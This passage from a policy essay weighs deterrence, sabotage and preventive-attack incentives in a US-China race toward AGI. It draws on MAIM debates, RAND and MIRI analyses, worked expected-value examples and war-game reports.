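Tan compares a nuclear first strike with a decision to deploy AGI before a rival does. In the model, I is the cost of acting, D is the cost of disaster and π is the chance that all goes well. In the nuclear case, a state that waits is safe, so the prize must be worth at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π to justify a strike. With I = 1, π = 90% and D = 99, this threshold is about 12. If D is ten times as large, it rises to about 111. In the AGI case, a state that waits suffers the same disaster if its rival's AI goes wrong, so D cancels out of the comparison. If the loser gets no share of the prize, deploying first is worthwhile once the prize exceeds I/π, or about 1.1, however large D is.

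Fear of disaster can even speed up the race. If a state thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of staying safe and its rival's only 85%, deploying first reduces the expected loss from disaster by 5% of D. With D = 99, the reduction is almost 5, which is more than the cost of acting, so the state would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this a "saviour premium".

The result assumes that the rival will deploy regardless. If restraint by one side made the other less likely to deploy, waiting would reduce the danger and D would no longer cancel out. Tan acknowledges a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. That model covers the choice before a race begins, while Tan's applies once it is under way.

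In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also gets different results from different assumptions. In the simplest of these RAND models, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or possible preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Adding risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control, can make cooperation possible. So shared danger may help two governments cooperate if they believe they can still influence each other, but it does little to persuade a government that is sure its rival will not stop.

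### Recognizing a bid for dominance

A state that wants to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance has to recognize the bid from abroad before it succeeds, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it could. Radar and satellites can usually detect incoming missiles, but a bid for AI dominance could be gradual. The rival might add a little more computing power and automation each month, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Strategists call this tactic salami slicing. Even if the project were in plain view, observers might not be able to tell how dangerous its AI was.

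David Abecassis makes a similar argument in *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A new model usually gets better at many things at once, so one built to write ordinary software may also be good at AI research. Developers themselves cannot predict how well their next model will find security flaws, and they often discover ways to get more out of a model after training it. A foreign intelligence service has to judge these abilities second-hand. Abecassis fears that if it waits until AI research is fully automated, there may be too little time left to act.

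False alarms are just as worrying. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any month that the rival has begun an intelligence recursion. The government's spies would detect a real recursion 90% of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 5% of ordinary months. When they report a recursion, they are right only about 15% of the time. If half of all recursions lead to dominance, the rival's chance of dominance after such a report is almost 8%. In the earlier example, the break-even chance of an ordinary reprisal would then be 87%, so the government could have reason to attack even if it knew the report was probably wrong.

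Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also want inspections, so that states can agree on earlier warning signs. States are supposed to win those inspections by threatening sabotage, but, as MIRI had already pointed out, without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

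Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that a deterrent threat needs a precise trigger. They argue that laws with vague words such as "reasonable" still influence behaviour, and that states can clarify their intentions as they go. In Delaney's example, nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for NATO to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never fire. This is a good argument when states lose little by staying well away from anything that might trigger a response, as Russian pilots can by flying elsewhere. It seems weaker for AI, because a government that stops well short of dangerous AI may think it is losing the race.

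Hendrycks and Khoja are more pessimistic than their critics in one respect. They write that "escalation is unavoidable" if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. Bundy claimed nearly the opposite, that rational leaders would hold back without any agreement simply because nuclear weapons existed.

Governments may also misjudge who controls the AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted when AlphaGo, a program built by the private company DeepMind, beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts treated AlphaGo's success as a sign of American state power.

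Sarah Kreps, a contributor to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that the long period of ambiguity before AGI raises the risk of miscalculation, so faster development might improve stability. Faster development would help if rivals were only unsure of each side's progress. If they fear AGI itself, it would leave less time for miscalculation but also bring AGI sooner.

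### A balance built on first strikes

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Michael Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction discouraged attacks because neither side could disarm the other, whereas MAIM depends on each side being able and ready to strike first. Mazarr and two colleagues had earlier warned that governments would watch each other with near-paranoia in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

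He also doubts that the attacks would work, because he thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. MIRI is also skeptical of covert sabotage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. If saboteurs spoil a training run, the developers can go back to the last good copy of the model. And a delay may not deter a government that thinks success would bring lasting security.

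Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research and would reveal its hostility by ignoring warnings. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to slow a project and gain information, but a weaker case for deterrence, because a rival that reveals its hostility this way has not been deterred.

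Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Together, these imply about a 25% chance that all three will happen. Raising all three estimates by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering them by ten gives 15%. The estimates are personal judgements, and Delaney says that China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong American response. If he is roughly right, MAIM is a serious possibility, but governments should not rely on it.

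Mazarr's alternative is closer to Bundy's idea. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, stay roughly level, improve their intelligence gathering and make their societies more resilient. He also wants them to keep enough different ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation.

In the worked example, ordinary retaliation deters only if waiting is fairly safe. Mazarr thinks it will be, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and many discoveries to need years of testing and manufacturing before they become useful. No single moment would give one side complete dominance. According to most reports he has seen, Chinese experts also expect a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

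This may be why neither government has attacked the other's AI so far. That restraint would not last if AI research sped up sharply. Rendall and colleagues think this speedup may already have begun, since AI coding agents now do so much of the work of building AI.

Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war unlikely in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. That is plausible, since the power of AGI would be known by then, and the state considering an attack would already have AGI and might expect to suffer less from any reprisal.

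### Making it safer to wait

According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, adversaries may be unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States will be the one to get it, and whether the United States would then threaten their survival. Suppose a government puts these chances at 50%, 40% and 50%. Their product is the 10% chance of domination in the worked example, where even an ordinary reprisal that is certain to come fails to deter. If American promises lowered only the last figure, from 50% to 20%, the chance of domination would fall to 4%. The break-even chance of reprisal would then drop from 110% to 50%, so an ordinary reprisal would deter if it were more likely than not.

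Uncertainty helps because it reduces how much reassurance a government needs. A government that was sure the United States would gain complete dominance would need almost complete trust in American intentions, but one with several doubts may need only a little reassurance. If such a government also expects to catch up later, the American promise has to last only a few years.

Promises about how a state will use overwhelming power are hard to believe, however. A state that breaks its word normally damages its reputation, but that may matter very little once nobody can resist it. An aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it was dominant. Even a sincere government may be replaced by a less restrained one, or may change its mind when conquest becomes easy. *Demonstrating Restraint* accepts that promises would probably not be enough if rivals were certain of American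 dominance and expected the worst.

### Fear of the unknown

The best argument for extending existential deterrence to AI is that nobody knows how bad the reprisal might be. A leader can picture losing a city and perhaps prepare for it, but a hidden superhuman model might do something nobody has thought of. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 2% chance that surviving AI could and would do as much harm as a nuclear reprisal. In the worked example with a 10% chance of the rival's dominance, the break-even chance is 1.1%, so the attacker should hold back. Ambiguity aversion should make leaders even more reluctant.

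Habit may also favour waiting. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments treat training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. A leader needs no special justification for waiting, but must defend an attack that rests on a guess about a technology most people have never seen. MIRI adds that states are often averse to risk and may turn down a gamble even when its expected outcome is favourable.

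But the same unknown model makes waiting more frightening. If learning about it raises the estimated chance of the rival's dominance from 10% to 20%, the break-even chance of a terrible reply rises to 2.1%, so a 2% chance no longer deters. As Abecassis puts it, the uncertainty "cuts both ways". It may make leaders careful, or lead them to assume the worst and strike first.

Unknown abilities therefore deter best when they seem dangerous only to an attacker. Israel's uncertain arsenal, Waltz's example, had this feature because Egypt did not have to fear the weapons if it left Israel alone. An AI power might come close to this if it had held advanced models for years without threatening anyone, or if it clearly used them for defence. Its rivals could then fear what the models would do in a war without worrying much about them in peacetime. A secret race in which each side expects the winner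 to dominate the other would be very different.

Leaders may also hold back because they do not believe in superintelligence. That would keep the peace, but it would not be deterrence, and it would end if they changed their minds. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the revised version of Burdette and Demelash's study, examines whether the race makes war more likely. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summed up the study's answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". He saw a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI may become could help leaders prepare but could also give them a reason to attack.

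### War games

No government has yet faced this decision, so the closest to direct evidence comes from games in which people play governments and AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports on one board game whose developers have watched many rounds. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI". Abecassis has seen players sabotage each other's AI in two other exercises. The American and Chinese sides commonly did this covertly, and both continued their projects at a slower pace. He had not seen even unrestricted cyberattacks or physical strikes stop AI development altogether, though he says his sample is limited.

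Players in the games attacked without knowing what would follow, which is evidence against the idea that doubt about reprisals is usually enough to deter an attack. The games also support the view that sabotage tends to slow AI development rather than stop it. But players do not have to live with the results of a war, and playing a game about transformative AI encourages them to believe that AI will be transformative. Real leaders would probably be more sceptical about AI and more cautious about war.

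The sabotage in Abecassis's exercises was mostly covert, so it is little evidence of whether the risk of nuclear retaliation would deter open strikes. Real events are only slightly better evidence, since Iran was already at war when it hit Amazon's data centres.

The claim that hidden AI would deter an attacker is still conjecture. Researchers could test it by running the same crisis game with several groups and changing only what the players know about the AI that might survive. They would also need to ask the players how dangerous waiting seemed, because news of a hidden model could increase the fear of both reprisal and domination.
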